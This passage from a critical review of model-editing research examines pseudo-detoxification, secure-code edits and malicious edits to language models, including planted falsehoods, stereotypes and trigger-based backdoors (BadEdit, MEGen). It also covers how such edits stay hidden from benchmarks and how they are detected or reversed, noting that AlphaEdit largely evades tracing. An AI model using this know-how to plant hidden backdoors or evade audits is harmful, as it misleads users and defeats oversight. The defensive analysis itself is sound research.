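The classifier also needs attack prompts in its training data. Without them, the share of safe answers to new questions with new attacks fell from 98.7 to 74.4 per cent. A new style of attack could cause a similar drop.

### Pseudo-detoxification

An edited model can also appear safe because it no longer produces meaningful text. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, call this pseudo-detoxification. In their example, a model answers a question about hacking a cash machine by repeating the word "Car". A safety classifier labels the answer harmless, so it counts as a success.

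To separate broken answers from safe ones, Dong and colleagues check each answer twice. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model from Google, judges whether it is safe. A separate program looks for severe repetition, which it can recognise in three ways:

- One token makes up most of the answer.
- The same sequences of tokens recur through much of the answer.
- The answer ends in a loop of nearly identical tokens.

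The program does not flag ordinary repetition, so it probably misses some broken answers. Dong and colleagues then count an answer as a failure if it is either unsafe or severely repetitive.

In the first test, on 50 SafeEdit cases, editing six models with DINM largely eliminated unsafe answers, but Llama3-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-7B produced almost nothing except repetition. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

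The settings explain part of this result. Dong and colleagues set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to 0.0005 for all six models. Wang and colleagues had used that rate for LLaMA2 and a rate 50 times smaller for Mistral, so the first experiment is a harsh test of DINM on Mistral. But Dong and colleagues also tried five learning rates and between 1 and 15 steps, and found a general trade-off in which stronger edits left fewer unsafe answers but more repetition. FT-M, a form of fine-tuning restricted to part of the model, showed the same pattern.

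### How broken answers change a score

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model answers 100 harmful prompts. Before the edit, 50 answers are safe and coherent, and 50 are unsafe. After the edit, the classifier labels 95 answers safe and 5 unsafe, but 40 of the 95 are severely repetitive.

| Measure (invented numbers) | Before | After | Gain in percentage points |
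|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that the classifier labels safe | 50% | 95% | 45 |
| Answers that are safe and not repetitive | 50% | 55% | 5 |

After the edit, the model fails on 5 + 40 = 45 prompts and succeeds on 55, and nearly all of the apparent gain came from broken text.

The repetitive answers have to stay in the total. Discarding them would raise the score to 55 out of 60, or 92 per cent, and would again hide the problem by leaving out the prompts on which the edit had broken the model.

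Some repetitive answers still contain a useful refusal, even if the repetition would irritate a user. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the edited model refuses to help sell stolen art, explains why, and then keeps repeating one sentence. If 25 of the 40 repetitive answers in the invented example were of this kind, the model would have refused or answered safely in 80 cases. A repetition detector cannot tell these answers from worthless ones, so a careful evaluation would have people read a sample of the flagged answers.

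Counting failures also does not reveal over-editing. A model that politely refused every request, including harmless ones, would have no failures on a test of only harmful prompts. Detoxification studies need both a check for broken answers and a test with harmless requests.

### Several edits and other languages

Dong and colleagues tested whether repairs accumulate by applying DINM to ten harmful cases one after another and checking all ten after each edit. If repairs did accumulate, the number of failures would fall steadily.

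It did so only for Llama2-7B. Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B became much more repetitive as the edits accumulated, while Ministral-8B gave more unsafe answers, apparently because the edits interfered with each other. Qwen2-7B, which had done best in the first experiment, got worse after more than eight edits. The exact number of edits that a model can take is uncertain because the researchers used one random set of ten cases in one order, but a repair method that can fail within ten edits is poorly suited to long-term maintenance.

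Dong and colleagues also translated 100 test cases into eight languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali. Qwen2-7B again gave the best results. The table shows how many of its 100 answers Gemini judged unsafe in the three settings that human annotators also checked.

| Language of the edit | Language of the test | Unsafe answers before | After DINM | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
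| English | English | 84 | 7 | 31 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 86 | 5 | 82 |
| English | Chinese | 86 | 3 | 41 |

The annotators agreed with Gemini on at least 95 per cent of the answers. DINM therefore produced a large, real improvement in Qwen2-7B, which carried over from English to Chinese.

The other models did much worse. DINM lost much of its effect in low-resource languages such as Bengali and Hindi, which have little training text, and in some languages it made Ministral-8B less safe. Edits in English mostly failed to protect these models against the same attacks in other languages. Other researchers have found that translating a harmful request into a low-resource language can help it get past a model's safeguards.

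Even in English, Dong and colleagues got different results on the 100 new cases than on the 50 they had used to choose the settings. A developer therefore cannot assume that settings that worked in one test will work in use.

### Editing models to write secure code

Unsafe output can also be code with a security flaw. In *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing makes such flaws less common. They used 710 pairs of functions, each with a flawed version and a fixed one. Each edit gives the model the code that comes before the flaw and trains it to continue with the start of the secure version. They applied all 710 edits in sequence to each of six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

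One study compared three editing methods with CoSec, which leaves the main model unchanged and uses a second, usually smaller model to steer each token choice towards secure code. One of the editing methods was a version of DINM that always changes the fifth layer from the end instead of searching for a layer. Another, UltraEdit, calculates the weight change directly, without repeated training steps.

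The main measure is the security ratio:

security ratio = secure completions / (all completions − duplicates − completions that do not compile)

CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw, classifies completions as secure or insecure. Across the six models and three settings for how randomly a model chooses its words, the average relative increase in the security ratio was 11.27 per cent with DINM, 6.54 per cent with UltraEdit and 1.46 per cent with CoSec. DINM raised the average ratio by about 7.5 percentage points, from 70.6 to 78.1 per cent. The abstract reports improvements of 15 to 25 per cent, but DINM reached 15 per cent in only 7 of the 18 combinations of model and setting.

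The ratio has a weakness similar to that of toxicity scores. Suppose a model writes 16 different completions that compile, and 12 of them, or 75 per cent, are secure. If an edit made three of the four insecure completions fail to compile, the ratio would rise to 12 out of 13, or 92 per cent, even though the model wrote no more secure code. Sun and colleagues therefore also measured whether the models could still solve ordinary programming tasks.

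The 710 pairs covered nine types of flaw from a public catalogue of software weaknesses. A second test used 29 prompts for 17 other types to check whether the effect of the edits extended beyond those nine. The two groups had no CodeQL rules in common.

The table gives simple averages over the six models. The last column shows the share of 164 Python tasks that a model solved in one attempt at the least random setting.

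| Method | Security ratio, edited types (%) | Security ratio, unseen types (%) | Programming tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 70.6 | 55.0 | 45.4 |
| DINM | 78.1 | 58.5 | 37.0 |
| UltraEdit | 75.0 | 58.5 | 41.8 |
| CoSec | 71.2 | 57.5 | 38.2 |

DINM's advantage over the original models shrank by about half on unseen types of flaw. UltraEdit's average gain on these types came entirely from two models, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and CodeGen-6B, while the other four hardly changed or got slightly worse. CoSec, which did little for the types it had trained on, did nearly as well as both editors on the unseen ones. The edits transfer to some extent, but a developer could not rely on them to prevent a type of flaw that was missing from the examples.

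DINM also reduced the share of programming tasks that LLaMA3.1-8B solved from 38.1 to 24.0 per cent, a loss few software developers would accept for a moderate gain in security.

Sun and colleagues reduced these side effects by training the UltraEdit models further on ordinary programming tasks, with a penalty for moving the edited weights away from their new values. They call this method SafeEdit, but it is unrelated to the toxicity benchmark of the same name. On CodeGuard+, which requires code to be both secure and correct, the average success rate over eight models was 50.3 per cent, compared with 44.3 per cent for the original models. This is better evidence of a useful repair than the security ratio because broken code cannot raise the score. But the extra training updates all the model's weights, so the result comes from editing and fine-tuning combined.

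### When ordinary edits weaken safety

Factual edits unrelated to safety can also make a model less safe. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* applied edits from zsRE and CounterFact one after another and tested the models' safety with ToxiGen and TruthfulQA. Most methods preserved general abilities for up to about 20 edits, but after a few dozen, even safety-trained models did worse on both safety tests.

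In ToxiGen, as the researchers used it, the model sorts statements into two classes, and in TruthfulQA it chooses the true answer from a list. Neither test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The results therefore show that edited models became worse at recognising toxic or false statements, but they are weaker evidence that the models became more willing to help someone cause harm.

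With many methods, the scores improved again at 100 edits, which the researchers attribute to the edits disrupting the model's knowledge. After 10,000 edits, the models responded to any input with an empty string or random characters. A toxicity classifier would probably classify such output as safe, which is an extreme form of pseudo-detoxification.

Some methods do less damage when many edits are made. In the same study, PMET, a locate-and-edit method related to MEMIT, left general abilities largely unchanged after hundreds of edits. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the effect of UltraEdit, a newer method, depended heavily on the model. After 710 edits, the share of programming tasks solved rose from 82.7 to 83.0 per cent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B but fell from 46.7 to 31.1 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B.

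These figures measure programming ability, so they do not show that a model still refuses harmful requests after hundreds of edits. A developer who uses editing to keep facts current would need to repeat the safety tests after each batch of edits, including tests with harmless requests and a check for broken answers.

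## How well malicious edits work and how hidden they stay

Researchers can often use a single edit to make a small open-weight model repeat a falsehood of their choice. They can also plant backdoors that activate almost every time the trigger appears. The edited models usually score nearly as well as before on general tests. But the models tested are fairly old and have at most 13 billion parameters, and none of the edits was made by a real attacker. Editing also has only a modest advantage over fine-tuning for planting a single falsehood.

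### False facts

The most detailed study of planted falsehoods is *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* The paper first appeared in 2024, and the AI conference AAAI published a peer-reviewed version in March 2026. The researchers tested five safety-trained chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They planted false claims using ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and a simple form of in-context editing, which puts the claim in the prompt without changing the weights.

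Some of the false claims contradict common knowledge, such as that vaccines contain microchips. Others are specialist falsehoods that use rare terms from chemistry, biology, geology, medicine or physics. The researchers used 100 claims of each type, asked for short answers, and used GPT-4 to compare the answers with the false target. They measured efficacy, generality and portability. In their examples, portability means that the falsehood still appears when the question uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

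The table gives simple averages over the five models.

| Method | Type of falsehood | Efficacy (%) | Generality (%) | Portability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Commonsense | 73.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 |
| ROME | Specialist | 65.2 | 47.6 | 15.6 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | Commonsense | 60.2 | 44.6 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | Specialist | 50.6 | 36.6 | 31.6 |
| In-context editing | Commonsense | 92.2 | 76.8 | 84.8 |
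| In-context editing | Specialist | 88.6 | 82.8 | 53.4 |

Efficacy varied widely between models. With ROME, efficacy on commonsense falsehoods was 90 per cent for Llama3-8B but 45 per cent for Alpaca-7B. With fine-tuning, it was 88 per cent for Llama3-8B and 29 per cent for one version of Mistral-7B. Since an attacker can discard failed attempts, the high scores are a better guide to the danger than the averages.

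The researchers conclude that commonsense falsehoods are easier to plant than specialist ones. However, the difference in efficacy is small, and ROME planted specialist claims more successfully in two of the five models. The clearest gap is in portability, and the test questions may explain part of it. One question replaces "tachyons" with "hypothetical particles", which also covers many other particles, so a model could reasonably answer differently even if the edit had worked.

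Other questions may make the edits look more successful than they are. One rephrased question asks what vaccines are "claimed" to contain, so an accurate model could answer by naming the conspiracy theory. Before any edit, Llama3-8B gave the false target for 10 per cent of the rephrased commonsense questions, compared with 1 per cent of the standard ones.

In-context editing scored highest, but the falsehood lasts only while its text stays in the prompt, so an attacker would have to control what enters each conversation. The relevant results for an altered model on a sharing platform are those for ROME and fine-tuning.

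### The wider effect of one biased sentence

The researchers also planted stereotypes. Their test questions describe two people and ask, for example, which of them is bad at mathematics, without giving enough information to tell. With ROME, the share of Llama3-8B's answers that matched the planted stereotype rose from 44 to 92 per cent for gender and from 14.8 to 100 per cent for race. The gender set contained only 25 sentences and the race set only 27, so one answer changes either result by about four percentage points.

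The results were more surprising on questions unrelated to the planted sentence, which the researchers took from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. They counted an answer as biased if it named a person or group when the right response was that nobody could know. The table shows the percentage of biased answers from Llama3-8B after an edit with one sentence about gender, averaged over five such sentences.

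| Subject of the questions | No edit | ROME | Fine-tuning | In-context editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 63.8 | 86.4 | 82.4 | 63.2 |
| Race | 29.6 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 29.6 |
| Religion | 68.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| Sexual orientation | 59.9 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| Disability | 78.7 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 77.6 |

One sentence about gender raised the score for race by more than 20 points with both ROME and fine-tuning. The size of the effect depended on the sentence. In the extended version of *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, the standard deviation of the race score across the five sentences was 11.6 points for ROME and 21.8 for fine-tuning.

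The researchers call this a "catastrophic" loss of fairness, but the score counts any definite answer as biased, whichever group it names, so it cannot distinguish prejudice from guessing. In one example, they edited a model to say that secretaries are women, then asked it about a couple in counselling. The model named the husband as the abuser, although nothing in the question identified one. The edit seems to have made the model more likely to guess about people in general, rather than more hostile towards women. That would still be harmful in software that screens job applicants.

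A test such as BBQ would probably reveal a change this broad, so a planted stereotype is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to avoid attention.

### Backdoors

A backdoor can avoid this problem because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, completing facts and giving opinions. With the trigger present, the models produced the attacker's chosen output in at least 96 per cent of cases on every task. Without it, their accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the unedited model's.

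The backdoor attack needed few examples and took only a few minutes on one graphics processor. Conventional fine-tuning on a full set of more than 67,000 examples took about 65 times as long for GPT-2 XL and 43 times as long for GPT-J. Fine-tuning on that much data succeeded in over 99 per cent of cases, so editing had almost no advantage in success rate, but editing did less damage. GPT-2 XL's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell from 44.5 to 31.6 per cent after fine-tuning and only to 44.3 per cent after the edit.

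Li and colleagues also checked whether later training would remove the backdoor by fine-tuning the edited models on the complete clean training sets for film reviews and news. The backdoor still worked in at least 99.9 per cent of cases for GPT-2 XL and in 85 to 89 per cent for GPT-J. The success rate of backdoors inserted by fine-tuning fell to 44 per cent or less. This comparison favours editing because the researchers made the fine-tuned backdoors with the same few examples as the edit. They do not report how long a backdoor made with the full training set would last.

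Further tests on three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters gave success rates between 91.6 and 100 per cent. Li and colleagues infer from their experiments that larger models need more examples. When they changed the labels the model had to use in the classification tasks, the success rate fell by about 20 percentage points on average, and to 58 per cent in one case.

Most of these tasks have short, simple answers, but some outputs were still worse than the edit was meant to produce. The researchers edited a model to express dislike of whatever topic a user raised, and in one example its output also included racist hate speech. An attacker may therefore be unable to predict all the harm a backdoor will do.

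Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024) studied chat models and longer answers in *MEGen*. Their backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat usually carried out the requested task while adding harmful content. In one example, the model began to summarise an article about a former baseball player, then called him dangerous and said he should be arrested. A reader could easily mistake these statements for part of the summary.

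The attack succeeded in more than 90 per cent of cases in most tests, but in only 63 per cent in one. Without the trigger, the harmful content appeared in at most 1.4 per cent of answers. The edits took about four minutes or less. After further training on clean data, the backdoor still worked in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. That training used QLoRA, which does not update the original weights, so it was less likely than full fine-tuning to overwrite the backdoor.

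On a second model, Baichuan2-7B-Chat, the backdoor worked in almost every case, but the edit reduced accuracy on ordinary film reviews from 89.9 to 70.8 per cent. Anyone who compared the edited model with the original on this task would notice the drop. These attacks therefore leave normal performance intact in only some models.

More recent research has widened the range of attacks. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 method called DualEdit, whose backdoors get past a safety-trained model's tendency to fall back on a safe answer. It also cites an experiment in which false facts planted in one language model spread to others communicating with it. Other work it reviews indicates that editing a few responses can weaken a model's refusals.

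### Malicious edits and reasoning

Mao and colleagues released their own benchmark in May 2026. It tests what happens when a model has to reason from a planted fact. The benchmark has 6,863 cases in three risk categories:

- **Misinformation** (5,936 cases) covers false facts and updates to outdated ones.
- **Bias** (127 cases) covers stereotypes about race, gender, religion, sexual orientation and disability. These cases come from *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*
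- **Safety violations** (800 cases) covers edits that lead a model to unsafe or unethical behaviour.

The cases come from four existing datasets, and some are ordinary edits relabelled as attacks. Of the misinformation cases, 1,868 come from a dataset of real-world updates. A survey of model editing would call such updates maintenance, but this benchmark counts them towards the success of an attack. High scores on these cases therefore show only that a method can change a fact.

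Most of the main results concern misinformation in three open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters: Llama3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Some questions ask for the planted fact directly. Others require several steps, such as finding the country where a person was born and then naming its head of state, so an edit that changes the country of birth also changes the expected answer.

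The table shows the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Before editing, the model gave the target answer to 22 per cent of the direct questions and the expected final answer to between 13 and 16 per cent of the multi-step ones.

| Method | Success on direct questions (%) | Locality (%) | Expected answers to multi-step questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Neurons | 21.1 | 95.8 | 16.8 |
| ROME | 99.1 | 41.7 | 21.0 |
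| MEMIT | 72.1 | 36.8 | 16.1 |
| IKE | 60.3 | 64.1 | 30.1 |
| WISE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 47.9 |

Knowledge Neurons, a method that changes individual neurons, had almost no effect. ROME changed nearly all the answers to direct questions about the planted fact, but it rarely produced the answer an attacker would want when a question depended on that fact through a longer chain of reasoning. This inconsistency limits the attack and could also make the edit easier to detect.

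In Mao and colleagues' results, IKE, an in-context method, did worse than ROME, which changes the weights, on direct questions with all three models. This contradicts their conclusion that in-context methods consistently have higher success rates than methods that change the weights. WISE did very well, but it keeps its edits in a side memory alongside the original weights, and a defender can notice this added memory more easily.

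The benchmark also includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, but only with methods that supply false facts when the model answers. With the most effective of these methods, GPT-3.5 gave the expected final answer to 63.2 per cent of multi-step questions, GPT-4 to 69.5 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 to 70.1 per cent. DeepSeek-R1's figure fell to 46.0 per cent when the researchers supplied all 3,000 sets of edits together.

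Mao and colleagues interpret these results as a sign that more capable models remain vulnerable and may even help a falsehood spread through a chain of reasoning. But people often want a model to answer from the text they give it, such as search results. The experiment shows the danger of letting an attacker choose that text, without showing that anyone could change these models' weights or that such a change would stay hidden.

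### Why general tests miss an edit

To measure stealth, Mao and colleagues gave models the same general tests before and after editing. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama3-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 62.20 to 61.10 per cent after misinformation edits with ROME.

On a test of 1,000 questions, a drop in accuracy from 62.2% to 61.1% would mean 611 right answers instead of 622. If exactly one question is about the planted fact, the falsehood itself accounts for only one of the 11 lost answers, or 0.1 percentage points, and the other ten result from side effects or chance. If no question is about the planted fact, the falsehood has no direct effect on the score, so even a test with thousands of questions on other subjects would miss it.

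The total fall in score is also too small to raise suspicion. The standard deviation across the edits was 0.92 points, almost as large as the fall. Ordinary fine-tuning can easily shift a score by that much, and a user who downloads a model with a new name may have no earlier score for comparison.

Researchers also cannot use such tests to distinguish a malicious edit from a useful one. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Llama3-8B scored 62.40 per cent on BoolQ before any edit and 61.12 per cent after misinformation edits with ROME. Using ROME to correct false answers appeared to do slightly more damage, with a score of 59.92 per cent.

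These results do not prove that the edited models kept their general knowledge. The BoolQ paper reported that always giving the more common answer would score 62 per cent. Llama3-8B-Instruct barely exceeded that before the edit, so its score reveals very little about what it knew. NaturalQuestions is more informative because it requires factual answers, and the same model's accuracy on it fell from 33.0 to 31.9 per cent.

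On a third test, the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the model scored 99.60 per cent both before and after the misinformation edits with ROME. That is implausibly high for a model of this size that has to answer without showing its working, so the researchers' marking may be faulty. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* reports an identical score for the unedited model, so the same doubt applies there.

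The locality results also conflict with the claim that ROME leaves the rest of the model largely intact. Llama3-8B-Instruct kept its original answer in only 41.7 per cent of cases on the questions that Mao and colleagues used to check for unwanted changes. BoolQ and the other general tests missed this damage, much as random questions did in the experiments by Meng and colleagues.

The two papers also offer less independent evidence on stealth than they seem to. For bias edits on Llama3-8B, Mao and colleagues report the same figures as *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, including the standard deviations. The misinformation figures differ, and both sets show only small changes, but the papers used many of the same tests, so a weakness in those tests would affect both.

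Stable scores show that general benchmarks are a poor way to find an edit, but not that other methods would miss it.

### The comparison with fine-tuning

Editing has only a small advantage over fine-tuning for planting a single falsehood. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, ROME had higher average efficacy than fine-tuning, but the two had similar portability on commonsense claims, and fine-tuning had about twice ROME's portability on specialist claims. Fine-tuning also passed the same stealth tests, with a BoolQ score of 62.00 per cent after misinformation edits. If editing were clearly better than fine-tuning at planting hidden changes, the argument that misuse depends on access to weights would be weaker.

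This is close to the fair comparison that the position paper lacks, since both methods planted the same claims and went through the same checks. But the researchers limited fine-tuning to one layer. It worked poorly on the two versions of Mistral-7B, and might have done better if tuned separately for each model. An attacker who did not know about ROME could probably still plant a falsehood without damaging a model's general scores.

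The case for using editing is stronger for backdoors, where Li and colleagues found that it greatly reduced the data and time needed. They did not compare it with fine-tuning methods that use less compute, such as LoRA, so the real advantage could be smaller.

The table shows how far each study tested its attacks.

| Study | Largest model with edited weights | Comparison with fine-tuning | Test after later training |
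|---|---|---|---|
| *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* | 8 billion parameters | One layer | No |
| Li and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Three methods | Yes |
| Qiu and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | None for success rates | Yes |
| Mao and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Stealth tests only | Not in the main results |

The newest model whose weights these researchers edited is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from September 2024. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the main models in the BadEdit experiments, date from 2019 and 2021. Many open-weight models are now much larger and differ in design and training. The 2024 version of *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* names a 70-billion-parameter model as a next step, but the version published in 2026 covers the same five small models.

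The persistence results cover only backdoors, and they come from the researchers who designed the attacks. Nobody in these studies checked whether a planted false fact survives when a user fine-tunes the model for another purpose. This matters because companies that download open-weight models often train them further before use. A backdoor with a rare trigger may survive because ordinary training data never contains the trigger, whereas a false version of a common fact might be corrected if the true version appears in the data.

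### PoisonGPT and evidence from outside the laboratory

Most laboratory studies test whether an edit works without distributing the edited model. In the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration, however, researchers at Mithril Security uploaded their altered GPT-J to Hugging Face. The model performed normally on benchmarks, which is consistent with the results of later stealth tests.

The PoisonGPT demonstration did not show that many people would download a maliciously edited model, choose it over a copy from a known publisher, or believe its output. GPT-J, the model it edited, was also small by later standards, so the demonstration doesn't supply the missing evidence about larger models.

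None of the studies discussed here documents a malicious edit outside research. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, the researchers "anticipate" that people may already have used editing to plant misinformation or bias in open-weight models, but they give no example.

The lack of a known attack is only weak evidence that none has happened, because users may mistake a planted falsehood for an ordinary error. But the difficulty of detecting attacks doesn't justify assuming that they are common. Someone who wants to spread a false claim can post it online or have an unedited model write articles about it, without persuading anyone to adopt a tampered model.

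To confirm a real case, an investigator would also need evidence from outside the model about who made the change, and why.

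## Whether edits can be detected, traced and reversed

Researchers can often identify an answer that someone has edited into a model, and often restore the original, without a description of the edit. The best results are for ROME on models with at most eight billion parameters. Tracing fails almost completely on AlphaEdit, a newer locate-and-edit method. Detecting an edit also does not show whether it was a repair or sabotage.

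### What a defender needs

Mazzia and colleagues called for "edit verification" but left the methods to future research. A defender may have four different goals, each requiring different information.

| Task | Method | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tell that someone edited a particular fact | A classifier that reads hidden states or output probabilities | Access to the model's internal states or probabilities, labelled examples and a list of suspect facts |
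| Tell that someone edited the model | Statistical tests on the weights and outputs | The weights, and figures from unedited models for comparison |
| Recover the new answer | EditScope, which trains part of the model to output it | The weights, the location of the edit and hundreds of practice edits |
| Restore the old answers to all edited facts | Removing the strongest components of the edited matrix | The weights and the location of the edit |
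| Restore the old answers to all edited facts | A mask that switches off some of the edited weights | The weights, and a mask trained with the original model's help |
| Restore the old answers to chosen facts only | Weakening selected parts of the strongest components | The weights, the location of the edits and a list of the facts to restore |

Edits are mostly easy to detect, trace and reverse with a clean copy of the original model, because comparing it with the edited model shows which weights have changed. After a single ROME edit, only one matrix differs, and the difference has rank one, which ordinary fine-tuning would be unlikely to produce. Copying the original matrix back removes the edit.

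Restoring the original weights would also discard any legitimate fine-tuning by the publisher. Defenders may also not know which original a model came from. Mao and colleagues found that malicious edits largely preserve a model's general abilities, so general benchmarks are no substitute for a clean copy.

### Detecting edited facts

*Has this Fact been Edited?*, a 2025 paper from the group behind the position paper, uses a classifier to predict whether a model's answer about a given fact comes from an edit. The classifier's inputs are the model's hidden states, which are its internal vectors, and its output probabilities.

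Edits can clearly change the probabilities a model gives its answers. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-2 XL gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045 before editing, and its new answers an average of 0.87 after ROME edits. In the three-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2, the average rose only from about 0.00002 to 0.0002, and the probabilities before and after editing overlapped much more. A detector that relied on probabilities alone would therefore work better on some models than on others.

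The bigger practical problem is deciding which facts to check. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of edited facts and wrongly flags 2 per cent of unedited ones (these numbers are invented). An auditor who checks 10,000 facts, one of which is edited, would get about 200 false alarms and would probably detect the edit. If the auditor did not check the edited fact, all the alarms would be false.

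Another 2025 paper, *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, tries to distinguish types of edit, such as misinformation and bias. This is the closest that detection research comes to separating malicious edits from benign ones, but it also starts from a list of suspect facts. Identifying an edit's type also doesn't establish the motive, since researchers might plant a biased sentence to test a safeguard, and a careless developer might insert a falsehood by mistake.

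Edits to facts are especially hard to sort in this way. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes the German chancellor from Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz. A year before Merz took office, the same edit would have made the model's answer false. The model's weights might look identical in both cases, so the defender needs an outside source to establish which answer is true.

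### Recovering the new answer

Youssef and colleagues propose a tracing method, EditScope, that is meant to recover the new answer directly from the edited matrix, without a list of suspect facts.

The researchers first make several hundred practice edits whose answers they know. They replace the usual prompt with five artificial tokens with fixed random vectors. Then they insert the edited matrices into the model one at a time and train a single layer until the model outputs the correct answer for each matrix. Since the input is always the same, the model can get the answer only from the matrix. After training, the researchers insert a matrix with an unknown edit and check the model's output.

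Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope on 600 edited matrices from 20 relations, such as a person's profession or a company's headquarters, and tested it on 300 others. Across four models edited with ROME or r-ROME, an improved version, EditScope identified the new answer in 88.5 to 99.7 per cent of cases. On 11 relations not in the training data, it succeeded in 85.5 to 99.7 per cent. Youssef and colleagues attribute this success mainly to overfitting, since an edit makes the new answer so probable that the model gives it even without the right question.

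Youssef and colleagues assume that the defender has no copy of the original matrix, but each of their training examples is that matrix with one practice edit added, which is a weakness. A defender with only the tampered model would have to make practice edits on top of the attacker's edit. That might work, but they did not test it.

The new answer is also only part of the edited fact. A separate classifier predicts which of 30 relations was edited from the matrix. It was right in 64.9 per cent of cases for GPT-2 XL and 26.6 per cent for LLaMA3-8B, against under 4 per cent for a random baseline. Neither method identifies the subject, so an auditor who learned that the answer was "Paris" and the relation was location would still have to work out that the edit concerned the Space Needle.

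### Why removing the strongest directions can undo an edit

Any matrix M can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

This is the singular value decomposition. Each term maps inputs along one direction, v, to outputs along another, u. The singular value σ is the strength of the term, and the terms are ordered from strongest to weakest.

ROME edits a model by adding a rank-one matrix to one of its weight matrices. If the added matrix is large enough, it becomes approximately the first term in the edited matrix's singular value decomposition. Deleting that term then removes the edit, even if nobody knows which fact was changed.

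A two-dimensional example shows how deleting a matrix's strongest term can remove an edit along with part of the original matrix. Suppose the original matrix has 1 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An edit adds 9 to the first entry, so the diagonal becomes 10 and 1. Deleting the strongest term leaves 0 and 1. This removes the original 1 as well as the edit, so the old output along that direction is not restored. In a real layer, the old answer may survive because many other directions also contribute to it.

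Now suppose the original diagonal is 1 and 3, and the edit adds only 1 to the first entry, giving 2 and 3. The strongest term is the 3, which the edit did not change. Deleting it damages other knowledge and leaves the edit in place. Weak edits are therefore harder to undo in this way.

Youssef and colleagues found both patterns in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest term closely matched ROME's addition, with a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. In LLaMA3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several strong terms. They therefore deleted different numbers of terms and checked how often the model's next token matched the original model's.

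| Edit made with | Model | New answer identified (%) | Original next token restored (%) | Terms deleted from each edited matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4 | 94.5 | 11 |
| ROME | GPT-J | 97.6 | 80.0 | 14 |
| ROME | LLaMA3-8B | 96.5 | 80.0 | 15 |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 62.9 | 13 |
| MEND | GPT-J | 99.7 | Over 70 | 1 |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2 | 54.9 | 33 |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2 | 74.8 | 54 |
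| AlphaEdit | GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 81 | 475 |
| AlphaEdit | LLaMA3-8B | 2.8 | 64 | 2,162 |

AlphaEdit changes the matrix only in directions that matter little for the knowledge it is meant to preserve, which makes the edit less prominent. With these edits, EditScope almost never found the new answer, although deleting hundreds or thousands of terms often restored the old one. An attacker who expected an audit could choose AlphaEdit for this reason.

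The figures are the best result for each model. Youssef and colleagues could find the best number of terms to delete because they knew the original answers, but a defender would have to guess it. With LLaMA3-8B, deleting one term restored only 5 per cent of the original tokens, while deleting 15 restored 80 per cent. Some edits also survive, and after one attempted reversal Qwen2.5-7B still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

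Reversal did little visible harm to other abilities. The edited LLaMA3-8B performed about as well on six general language tests after reversal as before it. In most models, removing an edit was easier than recovering the original answer, so a model could end up giving a third answer, neither the attacker's nor the original.

### Telling that someone edited the model

Deleting strong terms can also reveal that a model contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues gave models 100 passages of ordinary Wikipedia text, deleted between 0 and 15 terms, and counted how many different continuations each passage produced. The average for GPT-J was 1.37 before a ROME edit and 2.46 after it. For LLaMA3-8B, the average rose from 1.36 to 1.84.

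A simpler test measures how similar the matrix's rows are on average. ROME adds a multiple of the same vector to every row. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80 per cent of these additions point the same way, so the rows become much more alike and the edited matrix differs noticeably from the matrices in other layers. In LLaMA3-8B, about half point each way, so their effects largely cancel out and the average similarity does not change significantly.

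These tests compare edited models with the originals, but most models on a sharing platform have been fine-tuned. Fine-tuning might produce similar signs, and Youssef and colleagues do not test whether it does. The gap between two averages also does not establish the error rate, and a platform that scanned thousands of models would need to know how many harmless ones it would flag.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

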